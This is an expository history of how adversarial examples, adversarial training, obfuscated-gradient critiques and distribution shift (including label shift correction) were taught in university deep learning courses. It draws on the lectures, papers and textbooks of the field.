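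At the end, Goodfellow pointed students to cleverhans, an open-source library with standard implementations of the attacks. Stanford students had written their own attack, but anyone with the library could now run a standard one and compare their results with other people's. His conclusions on security were "Attacking is easy" and "Defending is difficult".

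## 2017 to 2021: adversarial examples get a lecture of their own

Stanford's CS231n covered adversarial examples twice in the spring of 2017. The course's *Schedule and Syllabus* (2017) lists them in the 16 May visualisation lecture, between feature visualisation and DeepDream, much as in earlier years. On 30 May, Goodfellow gave a guest lecture entirely on adversarial examples, with the same title as his Berkeley lecture. Students had already taken the midterm and handed in their last assignment, so they could use what he taught only in their final projects.

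### Goodfellow's argument against overfitting

*What are adversarial examples?* (Chadha, 2020) reports that Goodfellow told the class researchers had at first suspected overfitting, in which a model fits its training images closely but behaves erratically elsewhere. If so, each adversarial example would be a chance defect of one network, and a network with different parameters would make different mistakes. But in experiments, different models made the same mistakes, and a perturbation designed for one image often worked on others. Goodfellow concluded that the cause was systematic, and that the models might be underfitting instead.

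Goodfellow argued that a deep network can be too simple because modern networks, though nonlinear in their parameters, are close to linear in their inputs. For example, a tiny network might multiply its input x by a weight w₁ and the result by a weight w₂. Doubling x doubles the output, while doubling both weights quadruples it. Multiplying the weights together makes training difficult, but an attacker changes only x, and the output is linear in x.

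Radial basis function networks, which respond strongly only near stored points, resisted FGSM (the one-step attack that moves every pixel by ε). But shallow ones were not very accurate, and deeper ones were hard to train because their gradients were almost zero. Goodfellow hoped better optimisation methods would make such models practical.

The failed defences were much the same as in his Berkeley lecture, and several of the failures fit his argument. Weight decay and dropout reduce overfitting, so they should have helped if overfitting were the cause. An ensemble helps when its members make different mistakes, but they tend to make the same ones on adversarial examples.

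Adversarial training again did better than the rest. In the abstract of a talk that January, Goodfellow had called it "a partially effective defense strategy". But slides from a 2018 University of Toronto machine learning course list "adding adversarial noise at training time" among failed defences.

Goodfellow also argued that adversarial examples matter even without an attacker. Suppose a network predicts a car's speed from its blueprint. An engineer could use gradient ascent to adjust the blueprint and maximize the predicted speed. With current networks, the result would probably be an adversarial example, a blueprint for a poor car that the network predicts will be fast. Solving this problem might therefore help people design cars, chairs or drugs.

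Other teachers could now fill a whole session with this material. Arulraj (2019) did so at Georgia Tech in *Adversarial Training*, with slides based on Goodfellow's.

### Training against the worst permitted change

Goodfellow's lecture had a theory of the cause and a list of attacks, but no single definition of success for a defence. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, supplied one within weeks. Ordinary training looks for parameters θ that minimise the expected loss on unaltered inputs. They replaced that loss with the highest loss an attacker can cause:

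min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here S is the set of permitted changes, δ is one of them, L is the loss, and E is the average over the population of inputs x and labels y. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, S contained every change that shifted each pixel value by at most ε = 8 grey levels.

The inner maximisation is the attacker's problem of finding the permitted change to a given image that does the most damage when the network is fixed. The outer minimisation is the defender's problem of choosing parameters for which even the worst such change does little damage. Mądry and colleagues traced such objectives back to the statistician Abraham Wald in the 1940s.

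Earlier methods fit into the same formula. FGSM is a quick way to approximate a solution to the attacker's problem, and training on FGSM examples does the same for the defender's. The goal for a defence under this formula is to keep the loss small for every change in S, so that no permitted attack can succeed. Nobody can check every change, so in practice the defender relies on a good attack to find the worst one.

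### Projected gradient descent, line by line

Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient descent (PGD), which works much like the 2013 attack by Biggio and colleagues, with many small steps and a return to the budget whenever a step leaves it. In this sketch, `x0` is the original image:

```
x = x0 + random change of at most epsilon per pixel
repeat k times:
    g = gradient(loss(scores(x), correct), x)
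    x = x + step * sign(g)
    x = clip(x, x0 - epsilon, x0 + epsilon)
    x = clip(x, 0, 255)
return x
```

The attack starts from a random point within the budget. The first two lines of the loop take a smaller FGSM step. The first `clip` is the projection, which treats each pixel separately, and the second keeps the result a valid image.

Take a pixel with an original value of 100 and a budget of 8, so that it must stay between 92 and 108. If it starts at 103 and moves up in steps of 2, it goes to 105, 107 and 109, and the projection brings it back to 108. Despite the word "descent" in its name, the attack climbs the loss. (It descends the negative of the loss, which comes to the same thing.)

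In *Adversarial Examples and Robustness*, Haim (2021) taught PGD to a computer vision course at the Weizmann Institute as a game in a box that contains every image within the budget. The defender has to protect the whole box, while the attacker needs to find only one bad point. FGSM always lands on a corner because it moves every pixel by the full ε, but the worst point may be elsewhere. Suppose the loss rises as a pixel goes from 100 to 103, then falls, and is lower at 108 than at 100. FGSM follows the upward slope at 100 and jumps straight to 108. PGD with steps of 2 gets close to 103 and stays there.

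Adversarial training puts this attack inside the ordinary training loop:

```
for each batch of images x0 with labels y:
    x = pgd(x0, y)
    theta = theta - rate * gradient(loss(theta, x, y), theta)
```

Goodfellow and colleagues had given clean and adversarial images equal weight in 2014, but Mądry and colleagues trained only on adversarial images. With seven attack steps, each batch needs eight gradient computations instead of one, seven for the attack and one to update the model.

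The last line does not obviously lower the worst-case loss, because updating the parameters can also change which perturbation is worst. Mądry and colleagues used Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation, to justify the step. Under the theorem's conditions, the gradient at the worst perturbation gives a direction that also lowers the worst-case loss. Those conditions do not hold in practice, because rectified linear units have a kink at zero and PGD finds the worst perturbation only approximately. Even so, the loss fell steadily in their experiments.

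Mądry and colleagues also needed evidence that PGD finds nearly the worst change. They restarted it from 100,000 random points around individual test images. The attacks ended at many different places, but the losses there were similar, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better, but acknowledged that isolated points with a much higher loss could exist.

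The choice of attack also mattered for training. Networks trained on FGSM examples with a large ε resisted FGSM but had no robustness against PGD. Network size mattered too, because separating whole boxes takes a more complicated boundary than separating single points. Small networks trained against PGD assigned every image to the same class.

### Robust accuracy in 2017

Robust accuracy is a model's accuracy under a stated attack within a stated budget. For their CIFAR-10 network, Mądry and colleagues reported these results with ε = 8:

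| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% |
| PGD, 7 steps, made against a separately trained copy | 64.2% |

The same network reached 95.2% on clean images after ordinary training, so training for robustness lowered its clean accuracy by about 8 points. Even after robust training, 20-step PGD made the network misclassify nearly half of the images it otherwise classified correctly.

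A robust accuracy figure means little without the name of the attack used to measure it. Testing this network only with FGSM would have given 56.1%, over 10 points too high. PGD with 20 steps gives a better estimate, but it is still an upper limit because a stronger attack might lower it further.

The results on MNIST's handwritten digits were much better. The network classified 98.8% of clean digits correctly, and 89.3% under an attack of 100 steps with 20 restarts and ε = 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Mądry and colleagues called the CIFAR-10 results "still far from satisfactory" but thought robust networks might be within reach. All these figures date from 2017 and don't show how well the best defences perform now.

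### Defences that hid the gradient

Other researchers were proposing defences that appeared to do better than adversarial training. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) re-tested nine defences from papers accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). All nine were presented as robust against a white-box attacker, who knows the network and the defence in full. Athalye and colleagues left out two defences with mathematical proofs and one presented as stopping only attackers without access to the network.

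In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner found that seven of the nine ICLR defences they examined relied on obfuscated gradients. These defences deprived the attacker of a useful gradient for finding adversarial examples, but the examples still existed. Biggio and colleagues had a similar problem in 2013, when flat scores made their small networks look robust.

For instance, a defence might round every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 32 before classification. A slight change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero and PGD makes no progress. But a change from 111 to 113 moves the rounded value from 96 to 128, so the rounding that blocks PGD also greatly amplifies some small changes.

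Athalye and colleagues got past this kind of defence by running the rounding step normally on the forward pass and pretending on the backward pass that it wasn't there. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong, but over many steps it is good enough. They had a method for each way of hiding the gradient:

| Problem for the attacker | Typical cause | Way round it |
|---|---|---|
| The gradient is missing or wrong | A step without a useful derivative, such as rounding | Substitute a smooth approximation on the backward pass |
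| The gradient varies at random | Random changes to the input or the network | Average the gradient over many random draws |
| The gradient vanishes or explodes | A long loop that cleans the image before classification | Search only among images that the loop leaves unchanged |

With these methods, they circumvented six of the seven defences completely and one partially, always within the budget that each defence's designers had chosen. Used on their own, the six kept between 0% and 9% accuracy under attack. Two other defences did not rely on hidden gradients. One was the network of Mądry and colleagues, which kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10, about what Mądry's group had reported. The other used a variant of adversarial training and kept 15% at about half the budget used against Mądry's network.

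This is strong evidence against the seven defences, but weaker evidence for the other two. One successful attack refutes a defence, whereas its designers would have to rule out every attack to prove that it works. All nine also came from a single conference, so the proportion may not hold for defences in general.

Athalye and colleagues listed warning signs to look for when testing a defence. An iterative attack should do better than a one-step attack, and an attacker who knows the network should do better than one who doesn't. Allowing larger changes to the image should make attacks more successful, and with no limit they should always succeed, since the attacker could replace the image with a picture of something else. If random guessing finds adversarial examples where gradients do not, the gradients are misleading. A student can run most of these checks with a few extra lines of code.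 *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a textbook-length treatment from 2023, adopts the three types of obfuscated gradient as definitions and describes 2018 as "a loud year for adversarial attacks and defenses".

### Useful but fragile features

Goodfellow had argued that adversarial examples were systematic. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues proposed that they were systematic because the networks had learned real patterns in the data.

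"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" defines a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to mean 0 and variance 1. With labels y of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if the average of y × f(x) is positive, meaning that f(x) tends to agree with the label. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive after an attacker makes the most damaging permitted change to each image.

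Suppose one feature has an average agreement of 0.6, but the attacker can shift its value by 1.0 on any image. Under attack, its agreement falls to −0.4, so it points to the wrong label. A second feature has an average agreement of 0.4, but the attacker can shift it by at most 0.1, which leaves 0.3. Ordinary training doesn't account for the attacker, so it gives more weight to the first feature.

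To show that real images contain useful but fragile features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which almost nothing else was useful:

1. They took a photograph, say of a dog, and chose another class at random, say "cat".
2. They altered the photograph slightly so that an ordinary network classified it as a cat. People still saw a dog.
3. They labelled the altered photograph "cat" and added it to the new training set.
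4. They trained a new network on these pictures in the ordinary way, then tested it on unaltered photographs with correct labels.

The labels in this training set look random to a person. If adversarial perturbations were just noise that happened to cause errors in the first network, the new network would have learned nothing useful and would have been right about 10% of the time on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes.

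| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered photographs, random target classes | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered photographs, fixed target classes | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row comes from a harder version, in which all pictures from one class get the same wrong label. If every dog is labelled "cat", a network that learns to recognise dogs by their shape will label real dogs as cats. The network could score well on real photographs only by learning from the perturbations despite the misleading shapes, and it still got 43.7% right on CIFAR-10.

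Ilyas and colleagues also used an adversarially trained network to build images that kept mainly the features it relied on. A new network trained on these images, without adversarial training, had good accuracy both on ordinary test images and under attack. So the vulnerability depends on the data as well as the training method.

Their account also explains why attacks transfer. Networks trained on similar data learn similar fragile features, and a perturbation that flips those features will fool all of them. When the researchers trained five types of network on the relabelled images, the types that learned most from the images were also fooled most often by transferred attacks.

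The experiment shows that some adversarial perturbations carry useful information, but not that all of them do. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledged that Preetum Nakkiran had constructed adversarial examples that don't teach a network to classify. They also cited Gabriel Goh's finding that a small part of the accuracy with random targets could come from robust features leaking into the new training set. Leakage cannot explain the result with fixed targets, because there the robust features would lead the network to the wrong answer.

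*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical discussion, concludes that these features are not mere quirks of one training set, since they help classify new images. This is compatible with the linear explanation, which describes how many tiny changes add up to a large effect, while Ilyas and colleagues explain why the network gives weight to such patterns at all. The question remains open, and *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes a rival explanation in its title.

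### Do small pixel budgets describe real attackers?

All this work measured robustness to small changes to a given image. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) found that more than fifty papers on defences assumed much the same limits on attackers, and argued that few real attackers keep to them. They looked for a real product or system where an attacker would need to make a change that nobody could notice, and found no compelling example.

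The usual example of an attack was a stop sign altered so subtly that only a self-driving car would misread it. Gilmer and colleagues pointed out that an attacker could knock the sign over or put a bag over it. Designers have to prepare for missing signs anyway, since wind can blow them down. Someone illegally streaming a boxing match can try to get past a copyright filter by cropping the picture, since his viewers don't mind. Spammers who send text as an image make the image from scratch, so there is no original for it to resemble.

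The budget is also a poor measure of what people notice. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel is hard to see but can change many pixel values by more than the budget allows. Other changes with the same measured size as that shift are obvious.

Gilmer and colleagues showed this gap in the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, which nobody had yet broken within its perturbation limit. They let an attacker change only the background of each digit, but by any amount. The digits remained readable, but the network's accuracy fell to 0%. They also drew a line across each image at a random angle, and typically needed only six tries to cause a mistake.

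They added that a defence can make the simplest attack easier. An attacker who can choose the images can submit ordinary ones until the network gets one wrong. On the 2017 CIFAR-10 figures, this would take about 21 tries on average against the ordinary network, which misclassifies 4.8% of images, but only about 8 against the adversarially trained one, which misclassifies 12.7%.

Goodfellow, who co-wrote the critique, gave part of the reply to this objection. He and his colleagues had meant the small budget as a toy problem in 2014. It was easy to evaluate, because a tiny change should not alter the correct label, and they hoped solutions would carry over to other problems. Goodfellow still regarded such work as useful basic research on deep networks.

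He also disagreed with his co-authors about the loss of accuracy on ordinary images, arguing that the acceptable loss depends on how often attackers are present. Suppose the ordinary CIFAR-10 network gets 95.2% of ordinary images right and none under attack, while the adversarially trained network gets 87.3% of ordinary images right and 45.8% under attack. The second network is better overall only if attacks make up more than about 15% of its inputs.

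The reply is a good defence of the budget as a controlled test. The budget allowed Athalye and colleagues to show that particular claims were false, which would have been much harder with a vague definition of an attack. But the reply doesn't justify treating robust accuracy as a measure of security, and by 2018 solutions had not carried over as hoped. Gilmer and colleagues observed that the best methods optimised the chosen measure directly and did not seem to protect against other kinds of change.

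### A tutorial and two notebooks

Zico Kolter and Aleksander Mądry turned the min-max objective into teaching material with *Adversarial Robustness*, a tutorial at the 2018 NeurIPS conference (formerly NIPS). In the abstract, they promised to go beyond treating the subject solely as a security question. Their slides therefore begin with a problem that affects every user of machine learning, which is that people use a model on different distributions from the ones they trained it on.

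The tutorial's website has a chapter for each part of the objective. *Adversarial Robustness Tutorial Link* outlines an introduction, a chapter on linear models, and then chapters on "solving the inner maximization" and "solving the outer minimization". Linear models are a sensible place to start because one can write down the worst permitted change exactly, as Goodfellow and colleagues did for logistic regression.

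*L4.2 Adversarial Robustness* (Gu, 2021), a course lecture based on the tutorial, lists three ways to approach the inner problem for deep networks: local search, combinatorial optimisation and convex relaxation. Local search, which includes PGD, tries to find a successful attack, but failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists. Combinatorial optimisation can determine whether an attack exists, but quickly becomes too slow as networks grow. Convex relaxation replaces the problem with an easier one that allows for every possible attack and some impossible ones.

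If a relaxation shows that the correct class keeps a lead of at least 0.3 over all others under any permitted change, no attack within the budget can succeed on that image. If the guaranteed lead is only −0.2, the image may or may not be vulnerable, because the relaxation also includes outputs that no permitted change can produce. Students who learn this can tell a defence that has survived some attacks from one that has been proven robust within the budget.

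Other teachers who wrote their own lectures could still assign the tutorial, and notes for an MIT course recommend it as supplementary reading.

Students who only wanted to run an attack could more easily use the official tutorials for PyTorch and TensorFlow, the best-known libraries for building neural networks. Both include a notebook on FGSM. The PyTorch notebook attacks a classifier of handwritten digits, and the TensorFlow one alters a photograph of a Labrador. They show the effect quickly but cover only this one-step attack, not how to train or test a defence.

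### A full lecture at Berkeley in 2021

By 2021, a general deep learning course could cover most of this material in one session. Levine (2021) did so in *Adversarial Examples*, a lecture for Berkeley's CS182, *Designing, Visualizing and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*. He began by asking whether deep networks really generalise, then discussed distribution shift before turning to adversarial examples.

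Levine compared a network to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to the people around it. A network can likewise get the right answers in a way its designers did not intend. Levine gave the example of medical imaging. Hospitals have different machines and different proportions of sick patients, so a network trained on images from several hospitals can learn to recognise the machine and guess the diagnosis from that.

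He then explained calibration. If a network gives "wolf" a probability of 0.7, about seven in ten people shown such a picture should call it a wolf. On an out-of-distribution image, the network should assign low confidence to its answer, but it usually gives a wrong answer with high confidence.

In the part on adversarial examples, Levine set out the overfitting hypothesis and compared its predictions with the evidence:

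| Prediction if overfitting is the cause | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Different models have very different adversarial examples | The same examples often fool different models |
| Simple models, such as linear ones, escape the problem | Linear models have it too |
| The decision boundary near adversarial examples is highly irregular | The boundary appears to be fairly simple |

The evidence in the last row comes from experiments that Levine took from Goodfellow. One of them moves an image in two directions, one adversarial and one random, and maps the network's predictions. The prediction changes at a clear boundary along the adversarial direction but changes little along the random one, as expected of a nearly linear model.

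Levine concluded that overfitting was most likely not the cause, and favoured the linear explanation. He also cited Ilyas and colleagues for the idea that networks use these directions because they help them get the right answer. Their relabelling experiment is arguably better evidence against overfitting than anything in the table, since a network could hardly learn to classify new photographs from another network's accidental errors. Levine drew the same lesson about generalisation from both explanations, which was that a network trained on cats and dogs learns the patterns in its dataset and may extrapolate from them in strange ways.

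He opened the part on attacks with a warning that formal definitions can hide practical considerations: "Real attackers don't care about your definitions". As an example, he showed a digitally unedited photograph of a road sign that someone had altered. After FGSM, he introduced a more general attack that uses an ordinary optimiser over many steps to minimise both the size of the change and the network's score for the right answer. The attacker can choose how to measure the change, for example by how visible it is to people.

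Levine also covered attackers who cannot compute the network's gradient. They can train their own network and transfer the attack, or estimate the gradient by querying the target. To estimate it, the attacker changes one pixel value slightly and checks whether the loss goes up or down. A rough estimate is enough because FGSM needs only the gradient's sign for each value. For a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 values, the simplest version takes 3,073 queries, one for the original image and one for each value. Levine told students that there were ways to use fewer queries.

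Levine spent much less time on defences. He gave one method, adversarial training, and said that it usually lowers accuracy on ordinary test images. His slides do not cover obfuscated gradients or the warning signs that Athalye and colleagues had published three years earlier. A student could therefore leave knowing how to attack a network and train a more robust one, but not how to tell whether a claimed defence works.

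## 2018 to 2022: distribution shift enters through textbooks and deployment courses

Unlike adversarial examples, which reached students as a single surprising discovery about neural networks, distribution shift entered general deep learning courses from statistics and from engineers' experience with models that passed their tests and then failed in use. The online textbook Dive into Deep Learning combined these two sources.

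### A Berkeley session called "Environment"

In spring 2019, Alex Smola and Mu Li taught STAT 157, UC Berkeley's *Introduction to Deep Learning* (2019). The course loosely followed Dive into Deep Learning, the textbook they were writing with Aston Zhang and Zachary Lipton. The *Syllabus* (2019) lists a full 90-minute session on "Environment" for 19 February, after networks with hidden layers and before convolutional networks. It doesn't list adversarial examples, but the course may still have covered them, since Stanford's 2015 course taught them without listing them.

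Smola already knew the subject well. He had contributed to the 2009 volume edited by Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues, and had helped develop kernel mean matching, a method that chooses importance weights to make the training inputs resemble the inputs a model receives in use.

An early version of the chapter in the textbook Dive into Deep Learning is titled *Environment*, like the session. It covers only covariate shift, where the inputs change, and concept shift, where the correct labels change. It introduces covariate shift with a classifier that is trained on photographs of cats and dogs and then has to recognise them in cartoons.

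Most of its other examples are stories about failed projects. One company trained a roadside detector for self-driving cars on images from a game engine. The detector did well on test images from the same engine but was "a disaster" in a real car. The engine had drawn every roadside with the same texture, and the detector had learned to rely on that texture. In another story, the US Army trained a classifier to find tanks in a forest, but it learned to recognise shadows because the photographs with and without tanks were taken at different times of day. Gwern Branwen, a writer who searched for the origin of the tank story, concluded that it is probably an urban legend.

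The distribution shift chapter of Dive into Deep Learning derives importance weighting and explains how to estimate the weights with a second classifier. It ends by asking students to write a covariate shift detector and a corrector, but provides no code for either. One reader asked on the book's forum how the detector should work and left the corrector for later. Distribution shift was harder to turn into a quick exercise than adversarial examples, because a student could write an FGSM attack in two lines.

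### Counting pneumonia cases without diagnoses

The early chapter did not cover label shift, in which the labels change in frequency while the inputs typical of each label stay the same, although two of the textbook's authors had already worked on it. In *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) imagine a clinic that trains a pneumonia detector on chest X-rays in August, when 0.1% of patients have the disease. For several months the detector flags about 0.1% of patients, but in January it flags 5%. The detector is the same, so the patients must have changed, but without new diagnoses the clinic doesn't know how many are really ill.

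Pneumonia plausibly looks the same on an X-ray in January as in August. If so, the detector still catches the same share of ill patients and wrongly flags the same share of healthy ones. Covariate shift is the wrong assumption here because it would mean that a patient with a given cough is equally likely to have pneumonia in both months, but that probability rises during an epidemic.

Those two shares are enough to recover the true rate of illness. Suppose that a detector has 90% sensitivity, meaning that it flags 90% of ill people, and 80% specificity, meaning that it correctly clears 80% of healthy people. In use it flags 27% of cases. If π is the true share of ill people, then

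0.27 = 0.90π + 0.20(1 − π)

π = (0.27 − 0.20)/(0.90 − 0.20) = 0.10

So 10% are ill. In a group of 100, the detector flags 9 of the 10 ill people and 18 of the 90 healthy ones, for a total of 27.

The raw count can also be too low. Suppose the clinic's detector has 50% sensitivity and 99.95% specificity. It would flag about 0.1% of patients in August, as in the story. If it flags 5% in January, the true rate is about 9.9%. Lipton and colleagues suspected a rate above 5%, because a model trained when pneumonia was rare should underestimate its probability in doubtful cases.

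The estimate also gives the weights for retraining. If half of the people in the training data were ill, each ill person gets a weight of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 and each healthy person a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. If a well-calibrated model trained on the balanced data gave a patient a 50% chance of illness, the patient would get 10% after reweighting, because the odds fall from 1 to 0.2/1.8 = 1/9.

### The same calculation with a confusion matrix

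With more than two labels, a table of error rates replaces the two percentages. Each column of this confusion matrix holds one true label, and each row holds one prediction:

| | Ill | Healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| Cleared | 0.10 | 0.80 |

Write C for this matrix, p for the unknown shares of the true labels in use, and μ for the shares of the model's predictions in use. Then

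μ = C p, so p = C⁻¹ μ

To correct for label shift, a programmer measures the classifier's confusion matrix C on held-out training data, which has labels, and its average output μ on new data, which doesn't need labels. For a classifier with 1,000 classes, the programmer then solves for 1,000 label frequencies, however many pixels each image has. Correcting for covariate shift requires estimating p(x)/q(x) for whole images, which is much harder.

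Lipton and colleagues set three conditions: label shift must hold, every label that occurs in use must also occur in training, and the matrix must have an inverse. An inaccurate classifier can still meet the last condition. It fails if, for example, the detector flags 30% of ill people and 30% of healthy people, because the number of flags then doesn't depend on how many people are ill.

A weak classifier makes the estimate noisier. With 1,000 new patients, the 27% has a standard error of 1.4 percentage points. Dividing by 0.90 − 0.20 gives a standard error of 2.0 points for the estimated 10%. For a detector with 60% sensitivity and 50% specificity, the divisor would be only 0.10 and the standard error about 16 points. These calculations assume the two error rates are known exactly, but in practice they are also estimates.

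Noise can even produce impossible estimates. If the first detector by chance flagged 18% of a small sample, the formula would estimate that −3% of people are ill. A negative weight would reward the model for getting ill patients wrong, so Lipton and colleagues set such weights to zero. They also advise collecting equal numbers of each label for training where possible, since large weights make the estimate less certain.

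They tested the method on MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs. In one experiment they removed some of the 5s from the training and validation data, then tested whether the model's predictions on the validation and test sets had the same distribution. With half of the 5s gone, this test detected the shift more reliably than a kernel test that compared the images themselves. They also compared their weights with those of a kernel mean matching method, which they could not run on more than about 8,000 examples because it inverts a matrix with a row and a column for each example.

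In all these experiments, the researchers created the shift by resampling images according to their labels, which guaranteed that the label shift assumption held. The results show that the method works when the assumption holds, but not how often it holds in a hospital. If January's pneumonia were a milder strain and the detector's sensitivity fell to 60%, 17.5% of patients would have to be ill for it to flag 27%, but the formula would still give 10%. Lipton and colleagues suggest checking the assumption by reweighting the training inputs with the estimated weights and seeing whether they match the new inputs to within sampling error.

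Epidemiologists had published a forerunner of the estimator in 1966, for a screening test that was less accurate than a reference test. The researchers learned of this work only after submitting their paper, which added proofs and applied the idea to deep networks and images.

### How the textbook chapter changed

A later version of the chapter, Dive into Deep Learning's *Considering the Environment*, includes label shift and the matrix method. The online versions are undated, but chapter numbering and release notes narrow down their dates. The early version is numbered 3.16, which fits the layout of release 0.5, and the book's *Releases* notes list new English material in that release's third chapter. According to the notes for release 0.6, the writers heavily revised several chapters while teaching STAT 157. The book's *Release v0.15.0*, which followed a preview edition handed out at NeurIPS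 2019, lists revised descriptions of covariate and label shift and corrected mathematics.

| | Environment | Considering the Environment | Environment and Distribution Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probable date | Around the start of 2019 | Between spring 2019 and release 0.15 | Release 0.15 onwards |
| Kinds of shift | Covariate, concept | Covariate, label, concept | Covariate, label, concept |
| Main additions | | Proof that no method handles every shift; rule of thumb about causes; label shift correction | Definitions of risk and empirical risk; corrected formulas |

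The early version ends by calling any difference between training and test distributions covariate shift, although it has just explained concept shift. The later versions avoid this mistake and open with the lender who judges applicants by their shoes, so students learn early that using a model can change the data.

The middle version introduced new mistakes. It mixed up the symbols for the training and deployment distributions, then gave infinite weight to inputs whose weight was zero under its own formula. Readers on the Apache MXNet forum spotted the contradiction. One of them also asked about a line that defined label shift with p(x) = q(x), which should have been p(x|y) = q(x|y).

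A mistake in the label shift method lasted longer. The chapter defines each entry of the confusion matrix as a share of all predictions, but the equation that follows needs a share of each true label. In the balanced example, shares of all predictions would give this matrix:

| | Ill | Healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Cleared | 0.05 | 0.40 |

A student who solved the equation with these numbers would find that 20% of people are ill and 180% are healthy. These are the training weights of 0.2 and 1.8, not the shares of people. Lipton and colleagues had given both forms correctly in 2018. A reader on the Dive into Deep Learning forum, citing equation numbers from a later version, derived the correct form and asked whether he had missed something.

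Another reader asked why the chapter calls the blood test with student volunteers covariate shift, when diseases cause symptoms and the chapter recommends label shift for such cases. The reply was that covariate shift concerns features, such as age and diet. But neither assumption fits the example neatly. The healthy group in training consisted of students, so healthy blood looks different in use, and p(x|y) changes, which violates label shift. p(y|x) probably changes too, which would violate covariate shift, because everyone in training with an older man's hormone levels was a patient, while in use many such men are healthy.

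A third reader worried that the weights would make a model neglect a rare disease. The weights adjust for how often each label occurs, but not for how harmful each mistake is. With weights of 0.2 and 1.8, a missed patient counts one ninth as much as a false alarm. If missing a patient is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the programmer can multiply the first weight by 20, from 0.2 to 4.

By its own account, Dive into Deep Learning (2023) had reached version 1.0 by August 2023, and Cambridge University Press published the print edition that December. In print, Zhang and colleagues end the chapter on linear classification with a section on distribution shift. That chapter comes before the one on multilayer perceptrons, so students can learn about shift before they learn about hidden layers. The section takes up about 12 of the book's 574 pages.

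The available counts of universities using Zhang, Lipton and colleagues (2023), *Dive into Deep Learning*, come from the project itself. Cambridge University Press gives none on its page for the book. The front page of Deep Java Library's edition for Java programmers gives an earlier count of 175 universities in 40 countries, and the description of the book's code repository gives a later count of 500 universities in 70 countries. Neither count shows how many teachers covered distribution shift. According to the online chapter on the subject, impatient readers can skip the technical half, since nothing later depends on it.

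### Experiments that measured the damage

The textbook had stories and formulas but few measurements. Between 2019 and 2021, several studies measured how much accuracy ordinary models lose under distribution shift and tested whether special training methods help, which gave lecturers numbers to teach.

Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich's *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019) introduced ImageNet-C, a set of ImageNet's validation photographs damaged with 15 effects, such as noise, blur, snow and JPEG compression, each at five strengths. Models were tested on these effects without training on them. The accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, fell from about 76% on clean photographs to an average of about 40% on damaged ones. Newer networks made fewer mistakes than AlexNet on the damaged images, but mostly because they also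 made fewer on clean ones. Some special methods helped. For example, adding training images repainted in the styles of different artists lowered ResNet-50's error from 76.7 to 69.3, on a scale where AlexNet's error on damaged images is 100.

Benjamin Recht and colleagues (2019) tested a much milder shift in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* They collected 10,000 new photographs, following the original ImageNet procedure as closely as they could. Existing models lost 11 to 14 percentage points of accuracy on these photographs, and 3 to 15 on a new test set for CIFAR-10. The best models on the old images were generally also the best on the new ones, and the better models tended to lose less. Recht and colleagues concluded that accuracy fell because the new images were slightly harder, not because researchers had tuned their models to the old test sets over many years.

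*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom et al., 2020) traced much of the ImageNet drop to how the new images were selected. Recht's team had matched new images to old ones by the share of paid workers who agreed with each label. With only a few workers per image, some difficult images got high agreement by chance, so a new image was often harder than an old one with the same score. Correcting for this left about 3.6 points of the average 11.7-point drop unexplained. A lecturer who presents the whole drop as a failure to generalise therefore overstates that failure.

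Recht's team tested existing models and did not propose a remedy. Rohan Taori and colleagues compared 204 ImageNet models to look for one in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020). They found that robustness to artificial damage, such as added noise, hardly carried over to natural shifts, and that most methods designed to improve robustness did not help with those shifts. Training on larger and more varied datasets sometimes helped, but most of the performance gap remained.

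*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz, 2020) found that even the best method designed for domain generalisation barely beat ordinary training. Domain generalisation means training on several kinds of data, or domains, and testing on a kind the model has never seen. For instance, a model might train on photographs, paintings and cartoons, then be tested on sketches. The paper compared ordinary training with more than a dozen special methods on seven such datasets, using the same network and the same amount of tuning for each. Ordinary training averaged 66.6% accuracy, while the best special method, which aligns the statistics of features across domains, averaged 67.5%.

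Many earlier papers had reported larger gains, but most of the advantage disappeared when researchers chose settings such as the learning rate using only data from the training domains. This rule is fairer because picking the settings that work best on sketches requires labelled sketches, so sketches are no longer an unknown domain.

One of Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's seven datasets consists of digits whose colour predicts the label, with a different strength in each of three domains. When colour predicted the label about as well in testing as in training, ordinary training got about 72% right. When colour pointed to the wrong label in the test domain, it got about 10% right, and the special methods did no better. The training domains contained no sign that colour would reverse, so this failure is expected given the textbook's argument that no method can cope with every shift.

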